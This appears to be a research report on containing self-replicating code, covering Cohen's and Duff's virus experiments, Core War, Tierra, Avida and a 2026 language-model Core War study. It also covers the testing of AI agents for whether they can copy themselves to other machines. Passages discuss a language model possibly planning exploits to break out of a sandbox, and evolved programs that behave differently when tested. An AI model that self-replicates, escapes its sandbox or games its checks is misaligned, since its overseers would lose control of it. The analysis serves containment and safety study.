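# Containing self-replicating code in research: methods, escapes and lessons for testing AI agents

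## What self-replicating code is and what containing it means

Self-replicating code is a program that makes working copies of itself, or causes other software to make them. The earliest experiments came close to this. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that in 1953 the scientist Nils Aall Barricelli filled part of a Princeton computer's memory with numbers that copied themselves from one position to another. Programs that travel between machines followed in the 1970s. Since the mid-2020s, researchers have also tested whether AI agents (language models connected to software that lets them run commands) can install copies of themselves on other computers. Researchers do this work for very different reasons, but they all have to keep what they study in one place while it multiplies.

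### Viruses, worms and other replicators

The simplest self-replicating code is a short program that writes its own text into a new file and runs it. If it stops after one copy, it does no harm.

A virus is self-replicating code that spreads by inserting itself into other programs. The definition goes back to the computer scientist Fred Cohen, who also ran early experiments with viruses. A virus can be benign, and Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, described one that saves disk space. It looks for a program file that it has not yet compressed, asks the user's permission, compresses the file and attaches itself to the front. When the user next runs that program, the virus code runs first. It asks to compress another file, then unpacks the original program and starts it. The compressed programs take up less disk space but take slightly longer to start.

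A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network. Unlike a virus, it needs no host program, and *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) makes this difference central to its definition. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a useful worm that queries other computers on an office network and loads itself onto those it finds idle. "Replicator" means any self-replicating code, including programs that copy themselves only inside a simulated machine, which is a computer that exists purely in software.

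None of these definitions mentions malice, although people now commonly call any malicious program a virus. Kopriva (2024), in *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)*, considers that usage plainly incorrect. Cohen's mathematical version of the definition creates a more awkward problem for anyone writing rules for experiments, because it is too broad. Bontchev, in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, pointed out that it includes a compiler that compiles its own source code and a file manager that someone uses to copy itself. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, sensibly replied that users know what such tools do, give at least implied permission, and generally keep the copying under their control. A program becomes a containment problem when it can produce the next copy without anyone deciding that it should.

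The theory of self-replicating code predates the programs. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. The builder must hold a complete description of the new machine, plus rules for building it, so it seemed that each generation should be simpler than its parent. Von Neumann solved this problem in lectures of December 1949, later printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. One unit of his machine builds whatever a tape describes, another copies the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit coordinates the two. When the tape describes the machine itself, the machine builds a duplicate and gives it a copy of the tape. Because the tape serves as both instructions and plain data, it does not need to contain a description of itself, which would need a further description, and so on without end. The design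 was far too large for the computers of the day. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, by Pesavento, described a simplified version that became the first to run, some forty years after von Neumann's work.

Two of von Neumann's remarks in those lectures bear on containment. He observed that complicated organisms are highly improbable, but that once a single one has arisen by chance, it is enough to produce many more if its surroundings suit it. He also held that one cannot call an automaton good or bad without naming the environment in which it operates. Likewise, a replicator is a hazard only where something can run it. Spafford compared a virus, which relies on the computer to copy it, to the blueprints of a photocopier, which produce nothing until somebody follows them.

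### Containment, escape and release

In this report, containment means the measures that keep an experiment's self-replicating code from reaching machines or people not meant to have it. Network defenders use the word for a later stage, typically when a worm is already loose. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005), for example, uses it to mean blocking or slowing traffic between infected and uninfected machines.

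People belong in the definition because code can leave a laboratory on a disk or in an email as easily as over a cable. Cohen showed that if user A shares programs with B, and B shares with C, a path exists from A to C, whether or not B knows it. On an ordinary shared system, the perimeter of an experiment therefore includes everyone the participants' contacts can reach, as well as the participants. Cohen concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy, but conceded that it is unacceptable to anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work. Most real experiments compromise somewhere for that reason.

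An escape happens when a copy of the code, or an agent's actions, reach a system outside the experiment without the experimenter intending it. A release happens when someone deliberately starts self-replicating code on systems whose owners have not agreed to it. The two differ in intent and consent, not in the amount of damage. A student who runs a worm on a college network without asking has released it, even if the student thinks of it as a test. Gordon (1999) called experiments of that kind irresponsible.

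It can be hard to tell afterwards whether code escaped or was released. Reynolds recorded that observers of the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in November 1988, split between those who thought it had escaped during testing and those who thought its author had released it to expose security flaws. The distinction may matter less for ethics than for designing experiments, since the Internet Activities Board, which oversaw the network's technical development, declared in January 1989 that negligence in internet-wide experiments was unacceptable too. For experiment design, an escape is evidence that a particular barrier failed, while a release bypasses the laboratory's barriers and so gives no evidence about whether they work. A release can still show how well limits inside the code hold up on real machines.

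Publishing samples does not fit neatly into either category. Gordon reported the argument that putting a virus on the web amounts to releasing it, because its author cannot control what others do with it, but left the question open. *Future Threats* (Aycock and Maurushat, 2007) treated escape into the wild and publication by the researcher as separate matters. That distinction seems right, because publishing does not by itself start the code replicating. It does end the author's control over who holds the code, so it is best judged as a question of custody.

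### Why one copy can be enough

Escaped self-replicating code can spread without anyone choosing to copy it, unlike a leaked document, so the amount that first escapes is a poor guide to how much will exist a month later. Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, noted that the programmer cannot predict which systems the code will reach. Some may not have existed when the code was written, so nobody can have tested it on them. Bontchev also noted that if the programmer later finds a bug, the faulty copies will already have spread, and recalling them all is close to hopeless. Spafford added that old viruses would keep circulating for years even if nobody wrote new ones, because so many machines and archived disks carried them.

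Whether an escaped copy multiplies depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies that one copy produces before it is removed. For a worm that tries addresses at random, R is the number of attempts a copy makes in its lifetime multiplied by the chance that an attempt finds a vulnerable machine. Sellke and colleagues concluded that a worm's ability to spread depends on the total number of attempts a copy makes, not on how fast it makes them, so a slow worm that nobody notices can spread as well as a fast one.

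When R is below 1, the expected total number of copies is finite. At R = 0.8, for example, one escaped copy produces 0.8 copies on average, those produce 0.64, and so on. Counting the original, the expected total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − R) = 5. When R is above 1, the sum grows without limit, but the copies may still die out by chance while there are few of them. Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions*, warned against the common belief that R above 1 makes an epidemic inevitable and showed how to calculate the probability of extinction for diseases. The same calculation applies to code without modification.

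Call the chance of dying out q. Suppose the escaped copy produces k new ones. The whole line dies out only if all k of their lines die out, which has probability q multiplied by itself k times. Averaging over the possible values of k gives an equation for q. If k follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for many independent attempts that each rarely succeed, the equation is

q = exp(R(q − 1)).

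The equation always has the solution q = 1. When R exceeds 1, it also has a smaller solution, which is the true chance of extinction. With several independent starting copies, the extinction chances multiply. *Respondent-driven sampling and an unusual epidemic* (2014) gives the probability of a major outbreak from s initial cases as 1 − q^s.

| R | Average total copies from one escaped copy | Chance that one copy's line dies out | Chance that five independent lines all die out |
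|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | certain | certain |
| 0.8 | 5 | certain | certain |
| 0.95 | 20 | certain | certain |
| 1.1 | no limit | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | no limit | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 2 | no limit | 0.20 | 0.0003 |

At R = 2, one escape in five dies out on its own, so an experimenter who has had a lapse without consequences may just have been lucky. Extinction usually happens early. The chances of extinction within one, two and three generations are 0.135, 0.177 and 0.193, calculated by repeated substitution in the equation from q = 0. If copies are still alive in the third generation, the chance that they will die out unaided is about 1 percent.

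Outcomes also vary widely around the averages for R below 1. At R = 0.8 with Poisson offspring, 45 percent of escaped copies make no further copies, and a minority of long chains raise the average to 5. Sellke and colleagues worked through the example of Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours in July 2001. They calculated that if every machine had been limited to contacting 10,000 different addresses before being checked for infection, R would have been about 0.83. Ten initial infections would then have led to an average of about 60 in total, with a 95 percent probability of no more than 150.

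These figures rest on assumptions that an actual escape may break:

- Each copy reproduces independently of the others. Five copies on one company's network, all at the mercy of the same administrator, are closer to one starting copy than to five.
- Suitable machines never run out. In reality they do, which caps a large outbreak but hardly affects the early stage.
- R stays constant. Patching and removal push it down; a move into less protected networks pushes it up.
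- The first copy behaves like its descendants. If it lands somewhere unusual, its own prospects need a separate calculation.
- The number of offspring is Poisson-distributed. Miller also considered a case where each infected individual causes either three new infections or none. At an average of 2, the chance of dying out rises from 0.20 to 0.37.

The average 1/(1 − R) requires fewer assumptions than the extinction figures, since it needs only a steady R below 1 and not a particular distribution. In practice, the main difficulty is estimating R for code that has never run outside the laboratory.

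### Six kinds of barrier

Experimenters have relied on six kinds of barrier, usually several at a time:

- Code that cannot run elsewhere: the replicator's instructions mean something only to a special machine, often a simulated one.
- Isolated machines and networks: no cable, radio link or shared disk connects the experiment to anything else.
- Limits written into the code: the program checks a maximum number of copies, an expiry date or an invitation from the machine's owner before it copies itself.
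- Monitoring and stop commands: a separate program counts the copies, and a signal makes all of them halt.
- Clean-up: the experimenter removes every copy afterwards, including those on backups, and checks that none remain.
- Custody of samples: stored copies stay under lock, and only named people may receive them.

Using code that cannot run outside its test environment, isolation and custody all make a working copy less likely to escape. The first method also gives any stray copy an R of zero. Spafford considered fail-safe methods for virus research a major research topic in themselves. He suggested custom computing environments that differ enough from every existing system that the virus would not function at all outside them.

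Limits, stop commands and clean-up mostly act on copies that already exist, and each has its own weakness. Any programming error in a limit written into the code is copied along with the code. A stop command reaches only those copies that are connected and still listening for it. Bontchev noted that an attacker could also send a false "terminate" message to a useful program, and proposed digital signatures to prevent this. Clean-up has to remove every working copy. If R is 2 and the experimenter misses just one, the outbreak has about a four in five chance of starting again.

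## Running replicators on simulated machines: Core War and Tierra

Researchers who want code that cannot run outside the experiment usually run it on a simulated machine. The simulator is an ordinary program that imitates the machine and carries out the replicators' instructions. The game Core War introduced this idea to a wide public.

### Core War

The computer scientist A. K. Dewdney introduced Core War in *Scientific American* in May 1984. Two players each write a short program in Redcode, a simplified machine language Dewdney invented for the game, then watch the programs try to disable each other in a shared memory. Dewdney pointed out in a follow-up column, *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats*, that no computer comes equipped with Redcode, so players have to simulate one that does.

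The Memory Array Redcode Simulator (MARS) runs Core War. It puts two programs at random places in an array of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction encoded as a whole number. It then executes one instruction from each program in turn until it reaches a cell that it cannot execute. The program whose turn it is loses.

Addresses in Redcode are relative. An instruction can refer to the cell 100 places ahead, but a program cannot find out where in memory it is. The memory is also circular, so an instruction in cell 7,950 that writes 100 places ahead writes to cell 50.

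The shortest replicator in the game is a single instruction, MOV 0 1, known as Imp. Karonen writes in a guide to Redcode that it was probably the first Core War program. Imp copies the cell zero places away, which is Imp itself, into the next cell. MARS then executes the copy, so Imp travels through the memory one cell per turn.

Gemini, a longer program, shows how a replicator copies several instructions. If its ten instructions occupy cells 0 to 9, cell 0 holds a counter for where to read and cell 1 holds a counter for where to write.

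1. Gemini copies cell 0 to cell 100.
2. It checks whether the read counter has reached 9. If not, it adds 1 to both counters and copies the next cell, so that cell 1 goes to cell 101, cell 2 to cell 102, and so on.
3. After copying cell 9 to cell 109, it leaves the loop.
4. The copy contains one mistake. The write counter started at 99, but Gemini had already raised it to 100 by the time it copied that cell. Gemini therefore writes 99 into cell 101.
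5. Gemini jumps to cell 102, where the new copy starts building another in cells 200 to 209.

If nothing interferes, the eightieth copy lands back on cells 0 to 9.

The real processor executes only MARS, which looks up each Redcode instruction as a number and carries it out by changing other numbers in the array. Redcode has no instruction for opening a file or sending a message, and every address wraps round to a cell inside the array. A copy of Gemini on a disk would be ten numbers that a real processor cannot run as Redcode. By contrast, Apple Worm, which Dewdney described in the same follow-up column, was written in the Apple II's real machine code. It copied itself up through the computer's memory, erasing the program that had loaded it, until it crashed into the chips that held the system software.

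Core War also had a predecessor that ran without a simulator. In August 1961 three programmers at Bell Laboratories, Vyssotsky, McIlroy and Morris, began playing Darwin, in which self-copying programs fought over part of the memory of an IBM 7090. Their letter *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971) includes the original rules, which barred a program from looking outside the arena, using input or output, or writing beyond its own block without first notifying an umpire program. But the programs ran directly on the processor, so the umpire could not physically stop one that broke the rules. The players relied instead on showing each other all their programs after each round.

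The inventors knew that interpretation "would have guaranteed that the rules were obeyed", but they judged the honesty rule just as satisfactory and thought it probably made the game 20 or 30 times faster. That was a sensible choice for a few colleagues playing games that lasted under a minute. The honesty rule would not suit programs that mutate, because a mutant has no author to hold to the rules and can break one before anybody has read its code.

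### Why Ray gave up real machine code

In 1989 Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, planned to let self-copying programs evolve by natural selection in the memory of a real personal computer. According to *Artificial life* (Levy, 1992), he intended to isolate the machine, label it "containment facility" and put metal bars over the disk drive and serial port. These precautions would have had to hold for the whole experiment, and Levy thought negligence or sabotage could defeat them. A single program carried to a shared computer on campus could have reached the international network, where natural selection would have favoured the descendants that were hardest to eradicate.

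Ray took the plan to Los Alamos, where Christopher Langton and Doyne Farmer worked on artificial life. They advised simulating an imaginary computer inside the real one, so that the organisms' code would not work anywhere else. *The Virtual Computer*, which describes the resulting system, gives the same reason for the design. It says the "most urgent" objection to using real machine code is that viruses or worms could evolve and be hard to remove.

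Ray later rated the danger lower. In *The Virtual Machine*, Ray (1996) conceded that programs that evolved on a real computer might spread to others of the same kind, but thought they would probably not keep evolving or even reproducing there, because Ray would have had to modify the original machine heavily to make evolution possible. Ordinary computers do not flip bits at random in running programs, and they tend to crash if someone makes them do so. A simulated machine also solved this problem, because Ray could design its instruction set to tolerate mutation. The safer design was therefore also better for the science, though it ran more slowly.

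Ray called the system Tierra. Its organisms are short programs written in a language of 32 instructions. They locate code by matching patterns of instructions, which often still works after a mutation. They all live in one block of simulated memory. When this memory is 80 percent full, a part of the simulator called the reaper starts killing organisms, generally the oldest first, though faulty ones move up its queue faster. An organism can delay its death by executing instructions successfully, but not prevent it.

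The reaper limits growth from outside the organisms, so it avoids the main weakness of limits written into a replicator, which is that mutation can damage them. Ray needed such a limit because Tierra produced organisms that nobody had designed or could have checked for safety in advance. He started the first run, in January 1990, with one organism of 80 instructions, and parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared. They were too short to copy themselves, so they used their neighbours' copying code.

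### Tierra on the internet

By 1995 Ray had moved to ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, and wanted to run Tierra on thousands of networked computers, with organisms able to migrate between them. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) argued that this would be safe because an organism is only data outside the simulated machine, no more likely to run there than a Macintosh program is to run on an IBM PC. The organisms also do not access the network directly. When one executes an instruction to send itself elsewhere, the simulator, which does not evolve, passes the organism's code to another Tierra installation through a fixed channel.

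Ray compared this to email. Nobody can control the people who write messages, and some of them are malicious, but the mail program carries what they write safely because the messages are only data. Ray also promised hard limits on how much each organism could send, with charges for network use if these proved insufficient. Sun Microsystems had hired an outside expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project's security, but the proposal had no findings to report. Ray recorded that participants at a Tierra workshop unanimously dismissed the idea of organisms running wild on the network as unrealistic.

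Testing began in May 1996 on four machines. The system ran for five days with mutation switched off. When Ray's team switched mutation on, the system soon crashed with segmentation violations, which occur when a program tries to use memory it is not allowed to access. Mutated organisms had executed untested instructions, and the simulator code for several of these was faulty. The crashes did no reported harm, but they show that random mutation could expose faults in the simulator within days.

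Network traffic caused more lasting trouble. Organisms could request data on how fast and how crowded other machines were. The first organisms did this only when their data was out of date, but mutations damaged that check, and the affected organisms sent requests constantly. Early in a run, requests increased by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The team increased the processor time each request used to ten cycles and made it fatal for an organism to send one while an earlier reply was still unread.

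By December 1996 the Tierra network had about 140 machines at seven institutions in Japan, the United States and Europe. Two users had asked the team to remove Tierra from their computers, which suggests that some users did not agree to run it even though their institutions had. The team responded by making Tierra less noticeable, so that it ran in the background and paused for twenty minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse.

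On 14 February 1997 the team received a complaint that Tierra was congesting the network, and they withdrew to machines inside ATR, where they traced one cause. A burst of messages could leave a machine able to send but not receive. The simulator also killed every organism on each machine from time to time, on the assumption that migrants would repopulate it. Migrants could not reach a machine that had stopped receiving, so it was left with no working replicator. The simulator kept executing memory full of random instructions, about one in 64 of which was a request to another machine, and the resulting flood of requests lasted 24 hours.

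The team then removed the request instruction. Even so, a full-scale test in August 1997 overloaded the slower connections between sites, and at some better-connected sites Tierra accounted for as much as half of all traffic. Ray's team concluded that the normal level of activity was too high, and planned a server at each site to meter and limit everything going in or out. The original safeguard limited each organism, but total traffic could still grow as the organisms multiplied.

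In a run that began on 3 November 1997, organisms with separate reproductive and sensory parts survived long periods of evolution for the first time. Ray later reported in *Evolution of Complexity* that the number of specialised parts had risen from two to three. Blakeslee reported in the newspaper article *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* that the organisms were roaming 150 computers worldwide, but the November run used 60 machines, all inside ATR.

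Nobody reported an organism running outside Tierra during two years of testing, so the first half of Ray's argument appears to have held. The second half failed because traffic from the experiment obstructed people who had nothing to do with it, which could happen without any copy escaping.

### Where the argument can fail

The claim that code is harmless where it cannot execute depends on the simulator having no exploitable errors. Ray stressed that the simulator does not evolve, but this also means that any errors in it remain. The Core War simulator that Hesh (1986) posted in *cw sources (Part 1 of 1)* has an error in the routine that loads a player's program. The simulator's memory is an array of 8,192 cells plus one spare, and the routine copies the file into it until the file ends, without checking whether the array has ended first. If an 18-instruction program starts at cell 8,176,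 its last instruction overwrites whatever the simulator keeps next to the array in the host's real memory. Redcode's circular addressing does not prevent this, because it applies only once the program is running. A skilled attacker might have been able to use the error to take control of the simulator, though there is no sign that anyone tried.

The argument also depends on replicators being unable to trigger actions by the host. Core War and the original Tierra meet this condition. Networked Tierra had to relax it because its organisms' instructions caused real messages to be sent. The designers handled this risk quite well by having the simulator replace whatever address an organism supplied with the most similar one on its list of participating machines. But the simulator also added to that list any machine that sent it a message. A fixed list would have been safer, because outsiders could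 not have made themselves permitted destinations by contacting the simulator.

The comparison with email has become less convincing, because whether a message is "just data" depends on what the receiving software does with it, and that can change after the experimenter has made the safety case. Ackley (2000), in *Real artificial life*, noted that the Melissa virus, which spread by email, had been reported on more than 80,000 computers in under two weeks in 1999, and complained that software companies were racing to find new ways of "embedding code inside data". Tierra's organisms stayed inert outside the simulator because no other program treated them as instructions. Redcode programs do not have quite that protection, since several hundred readers had obtained Dewdney's guidelines within a year and many of them wrote simulators. A warrior taken from one enthusiast's machine would run on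 another's, but a person would have to move it there.

The hardest assumption to judge is that replicators cannot search for flaws. Natural selection has no foresight, but it tries a great many variants and keeps whatever copies itself best. Charles Ofria encountered this problem with Avida, a successor to Tierra that gives each organism its own memory and rewards it for solving logic problems. He wanted to prevent organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so the system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

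The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then reproduced quickly in the main population. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the main environment. This helped, but organisms then evolved that randomly performed or skipped the tasks that sped up their reproduction. Some passed the test by luck and reproduced faster afterwards.

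These organisms defeated a test but never left the simulator. Every mutant that passed Ofria's test gained an immediate advantage, so selection favored it. Breaking out of a simulator would probably take several precise steps, none of which would help an organism copy itself until the last one succeeded, and perhaps not even then. I think Avida is therefore strong evidence against relying on a fixed test to screen evolving replicators, but only weak evidence that they would find a way out to the host. They can still trigger a fault by accident, as Tierra's crashes in 1996 showed.

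### Language models as programmers

In *Computational Life*, a 2024 study by Alakuijala and colleagues, self-replicating programs emerged spontaneously as programs in a minimal language interacted. Experimenters who work this way have no replicator to inspect beforehand, so containment has to be in place before the run starts.

In *Digital Red Queen* (January 2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and the company Sakana AI gave the language model GPT-4.1 mini a short Redcode manual and asked it to write Core War programs and then improve them. Their system ran each candidate in the simulator and kept the best one of each behavioural type. At every moment of a battle, the surviving programs share a fixed number of points, so a program scores by lasting and by eliminating others. Programs earn no points for copying themselves, but copying is a good way to survive, and one of the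 resulting programs both copied itself and bombed the rest of the memory.

Selection greatly improved the programs. A program that the model wrote in one attempt beat an average of 1.7 percent of 294 human-written opponents. After 1,000 rounds of revision against each opponent, the resulting specialists could together beat 89.1 percent, but each beat or tied with only 27.9 percent on average. When Kumar and colleagues instead made each new program fight all its predecessors, the programs became better all-rounders, and programs from separate runs came to behave more alike.

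They repeat Ray's safety argument in stronger terms, saying that the artificial machine and language make it "impossible for any generated code to execute outside the sandbox". That is a fair description of Redcode, provided the simulator is correct. The simulator they used is written in Python, which normally stops with an error when a program writes past the end of an array, so the mistake in the 1986 code would be much less dangerous there.

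However, a language model weakens the assumption about searching. Unlike random mutation, a model may have been trained on text about simulators and their typical faults, and could in principle plan several steps that only help when combined. Nothing in this experiment encouraged it to exploit such faults. The model returned text, had no tools and gained points only for winning battles. The simulator contained only the code the model wrote, while the model itself ran outside it on ordinary computers.

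Kumar and colleagues suggest applying the same method to real cybersecurity, including finding exploits. The safety argument would not carry over, because it depends on Redcode rather than the method. Programs that have to work on real systems can also work on other real systems, so the experimenter needs to isolate them, for instance with a hypervisor.

### Has anything escaped?

The published accounts of Core War, Tierra, Avida and Digital Red Queen discussed here describe no case of a replicator escaping its simulated machine and running on the host. This finding is limited by the search, which covered a small number of papers, columns and project notes, mostly by the people who built the systems. The search did not cover the bug reports, newsgroups and mailing lists through which hobbyists have exchanged simulators since the 1980s, and it did not find the results of Shimomura's review.

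The Tierra record deserves somewhat more weight than the others because Ray's team described crashes, floods and complaints in detail, even when they were embarrassing. The team would probably have recorded any escape they noticed, but they were much less likely to notice an organism that left as inert data, for example in a backup of somebody's disk.

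## Virus experiments on shared computers: Fred Cohen and Tom Duff

Fred Cohen and Tom Duff each put working viruses on computers that their colleagues were using. They wanted to find out how quickly a virus passes between people who share a computer and run each other's programs, which simulated machines cannot show. Cohen had permission and kept tight controls on his experiments in 1983. Duff, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, ran his much more loosely in 1987 and spent far longer cleaning up.

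### Cohen's five runs

In 1983 Cohen was a graduate student at the University of Southern California. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) dates the idea for the virus to 3 November that year. He wrote it in eight hours on a VAX 11/750, a shared minicomputer running the Unix operating system. By 10 November he had obtained permission, run five experiments and demonstrated the virus to a computer security seminar.

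The permission came through Leonard Adleman, who taught the class. In an account published in 2017 by WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, Adleman recalled telling Cohen that the program would obviously work and there was no point in trying it. Cohen insisted, so Adleman asked the chairman of the computer science department, who said "Sure, why not?" The people in charge of the computer had agreed to the experiment, but most of the department's staff and students, who all used the machine and whose files might carry the virus, had not. Zandi (2014), in *Computer Virus*, an article for the university, adds that Cohen was a systems administrator on the test machine. If so, the chairman's approval mattered more, since Cohen could hardly approve his own experiment.

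Cohen put the virus at the start of a new program called vd, which drew a picture of how files were organised, and advertised vd on the system's bulletin board. The virus ran with the access rights of whoever started vd, so it could reach files that Cohen could not. The virus took less than half a second to infect a file, and nobody noticed the delay.

Cohen's main precaution was to perform every infection by hand, so a forgotten copy could not have multiplied without him. The virus did no damage and only reported back. Cohen also added traces to record where it went, put access controls on the infection process, and kept the code in separately encrypted segments so that nobody else could easily use it. After each experiment he disinfected the files to protect users' privacy.

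In all five runs Cohen gained every right on the system in under an hour. The fastest run took less than five minutes and the average was under thirty. Even people who knew about the attack were infected. Adleman was right that the attack would work, but Cohen had not expected it to work so quickly. The times are hard to interpret because Cohen does not explain how the manual step fitted into a takeover lasting five minutes. They probably reflect how soon people try a new program more than how fast an unattended virus would have spread.

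### The ban

When Cohen announced the results, the administrators banned all further security experiments on the system. The ban covered planned work that might have improved security, including traces to help detect viruses and tests of stronger passwords.

Cohen then sought permission to test other operating systems and wrote prototypes for three of them, which took 6 to 30 hours each. After months of negotiation, the administrators refused permission. Cohen had offered to let the facility's programmers and security officers watch everything, but the security officer would not read any of the proposals. The administrators also refused to let him study sanitised copies of their logs.

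Their reasons are known only second-hand. Adleman recalled that once word of the success got out, other people began to think about what such programs could do, and the chairman wanted no more such experiments on the department's computer. Cohen called the refusals a "fear reaction". Dembart's magazine article of the time, *Attack of the Computer Virus*, reported that Cohen understood the university's caution but thought it shortsighted. Jerry Lobel, who managed computer security at Honeywell Information Systems, told Dembart that no responsible expert should even discuss viruses in public. Lobel argued that a halfway decent programmer could work out how to write one in half a day, and that if enough people heard of the idea, one of them would be crazy enough to try.

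Cohen argued that a ban stops only the people who obey it. If one user can take over a system without exploiting a bug, others can too, and it is better for a friendly researcher to find this out first. Lobel's estimate supports Cohen, since keeping quiet gives little protection against something that takes half a day to invent. *Computer Virus Infections*, a now-declassified paper from the US National Security Agency, used Cohen's measurements to call for research into both viral attacks and defences. It also warned that knee-jerk reactions could cause more problems than they solved.

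But Cohen's argument is only about intent, and a trustworthy experimenter can still lose control of a virus. A chairman whose whole department relied on one computer had good reason to worry about that. The administrators' refusal to share sanitised logs is harder to defend, because studying them would not have put a virus on any machine.

### Two safer designs

In July 1984 Cohen got two weeks on a Univac 1108 belonging to a company that asked not to be named. The owners had agreed in principle within hours, but settling the details took months. This time no outsiders were using the computer. It ran with one system disk, one terminal, one printer and accounts created for the experiment. The virus infected one file at a time, about 20 seconds each, so that an audience of about ten administrators, programmers and security officers could follow its progress.

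The Univac's operating system enforced the Bell-LaPadula rules, which protect military secrets by preventing users from reading information above their clearance or writing to a lower level. These rules allow a user with high clearance to run a program written by someone with low clearance. Cohen's virus spread to higher clearance levels this way, without exploiting any bug.

Using a reserved machine made the test much safer, but it meant Cohen could not measure how long a virus would take to cross security levels among people doing their normal work. He could show that it would cross them, but his table of results gives no takeover times for the Univac.

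In August 1984 Cohen estimated those takeover times without using a virus. He got permission to add monitoring to a VAX running Unix, recorded how its users shared programs, and calculated how a virus would have spread. The estimates ranged from 30 seconds to 48 hours and averaged 30 minutes, much like the results of the live runs. The monitoring also showed that a few users accounted for most of the sharing, so protecting them would have slowed a virus greatly.

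This method is a good first option for anyone who wants to measure spread, but it records only the sharing that the monitoring can detect. Cohen knew that it missed some, so he considered the estimated times too long. He could also check the estimates against the live runs, which a researcher starting from scratch would not have.

### Duff's virus at Bell Labs

*Experience with Viruses on UNIX Systems* (Duff, 1989) described a 331-byte virus that copied itself into unused space inside program files. It searched only the directory where someone ran it, and it worked only on VAX computers with a compatible version of Unix. Within those bounds, it spread without Duff's help. The paper mentions no expiry date, limit on copies or stop command, and no permission from the machines' owners or users.

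| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 1987 | Duff puts the virus in the personal program directories of 14 users of a shared VAX called Arend. |
| 11 July | It has spread only among Duff's own files, where it got loose during testing. None of the 14 users has noticed. Duff puts an infected copy of a common command in two directories that several people use. |
| 21 July to 7 August | Users trigger the virus three times, and it infects four more files. |
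| 10 September | With no further spread on Arend, Duff puts infected copies in 48 directories on Coma, the busiest machine in the research center. The virus infects 11 more files that day. |
| 11 September | It infects another 25 files, including a new version of wc, a standard Unix command. Automatic software distribution carries the infected wc to 45 other systems. |
| 18 September | Duff stops the experiment, with 466 infected files on 46 systems. |
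| 14 October | The developers of a secure version of Unix turn on its protections and soon encounter copies that have survived the clean-up. |
| Almost a year after the experiments ended | The virus reappears, probably from backups. |

The virus hardly spread on Arend for sixteen weeks, and an estimate of its reproduction number from that machine would have been well below 1. Duff then moved the same code to a busier machine with many more starting copies, and it reached 45 more systems in about a week. One of the files it infected there happened to be due for distribution. Slow spread in one place is therefore poor evidence that a virus is safe to run in another.

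Users were not a reliable way to detect the virus either. Only four of the 48 people on Coma noticed that someone had tampered with their directories. Duff told them something like "yes, I put it there" or "I'll tell you later", and they left the files alone because they trusted a colleague. Nobody had described the experiment to them, so they could not consent to it.

Putting the virus on Arend and Coma counts as a release, unless Duff had permission that the paper doesn't mention. Its spread to the other 45 systems was an escape, since Duff described that spread as inadvertent.

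### How software distribution spread it

Bell Labs used the distribution system to keep its Unix machines up to date. A virus could normally spread to another machine only when a user ran an infected program with access to files there. The distribution system removed this delay by installing the infected wc on 45 systems as a routine update.

Duff advised people who distribute software to send only clean, newly compiled copies and to avoid versions used for testing. That is sensible but would not have been enough here, because the virus infected a newly compiled copy of wc before it was shipped. A safer procedure is to build software on a machine unconnected to the experiment, immediately record a checksum (a short number calculated from a file's contents), and check that it still matches before sending the file out. Duff recommended checksums for detecting changes to installed programs,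 and the same check would probably have detected the infection in wc before it was shipped.

Duff also suggested changing Unix so that altering a program would cancel its permission to run until an administrator approved it again. This would have stopped many viruses, though not those that infect scripts, which other programs read and carry out. Duff doubted that anyone would test the change, because it would inconvenience colleagues.

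An experimenter can avoid most of this trouble by listing and switching off, before starting, every automatic process that takes files from the test machine, including software updates, shared network folders and backups.

### A cure that crashed the machines

Duff's clean-up program examined every file on a machine and repaired the infected ones. Cohen had warned in his 1987 paper that if a system keeps running during clean-up, the virus can reinfect repaired programs, and the clean-up may never end. Duff's program prevented reinfection by disabling the virus in each infected file but leaving its remains in place, where they filled the space that a new copy would have needed.

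Duff sent the program to about fifty machines through the same distribution system that had spread the virus. Within minutes about sixteen of them crashed, including the one he was using. When it restarted, Duff ran the program again and crashed another sixteen. He did not conclude that the crashes must be his fault until after a third attempt. The program was reading every file it could find, and because of a bug in Unix, each read of one special file had a one in three chance of crashing the machine.

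A single trial run would have missed this problem two times out of three. Ten runs on a spare machine would have missed it less than 2 percent of the time ((2/3)^10). Duff could have done those runs in May, before there was anything to clean up. Testing a cure matters more than its harmless purpose suggests, because a cure often needs more access than the virus. Duff's virus had the access of whoever ran it, while the clean-up program ran with full administrator rights everywhere. Cleaning the machines took about two weeks, including time lost to the crashes and similar problems.

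### The machine that refused the cure

The virus also infected Giacobini, the machine on which Doug McIlroy and Jim Reeds were developing their secure version of Unix. They had probably accepted the infected wc as a routine update, but they did not accept the clean-up program. The virus therefore kept spreading there for almost four weeks after Duff thought the experiment was over.

When McIlroy and Reeds turned on their security features in October, programs began to crash. Reeds had been modifying the core of the operating system and assumed he had caused the crashes. He took a night and a half to discover the virus, partly by comparing programs with the same ones on other machines. By then it had infected dozens of files and gained administrator rights. Reeds wrote that his hurried disinfecting had muddled the modification dates that might have shown where the virus came from.

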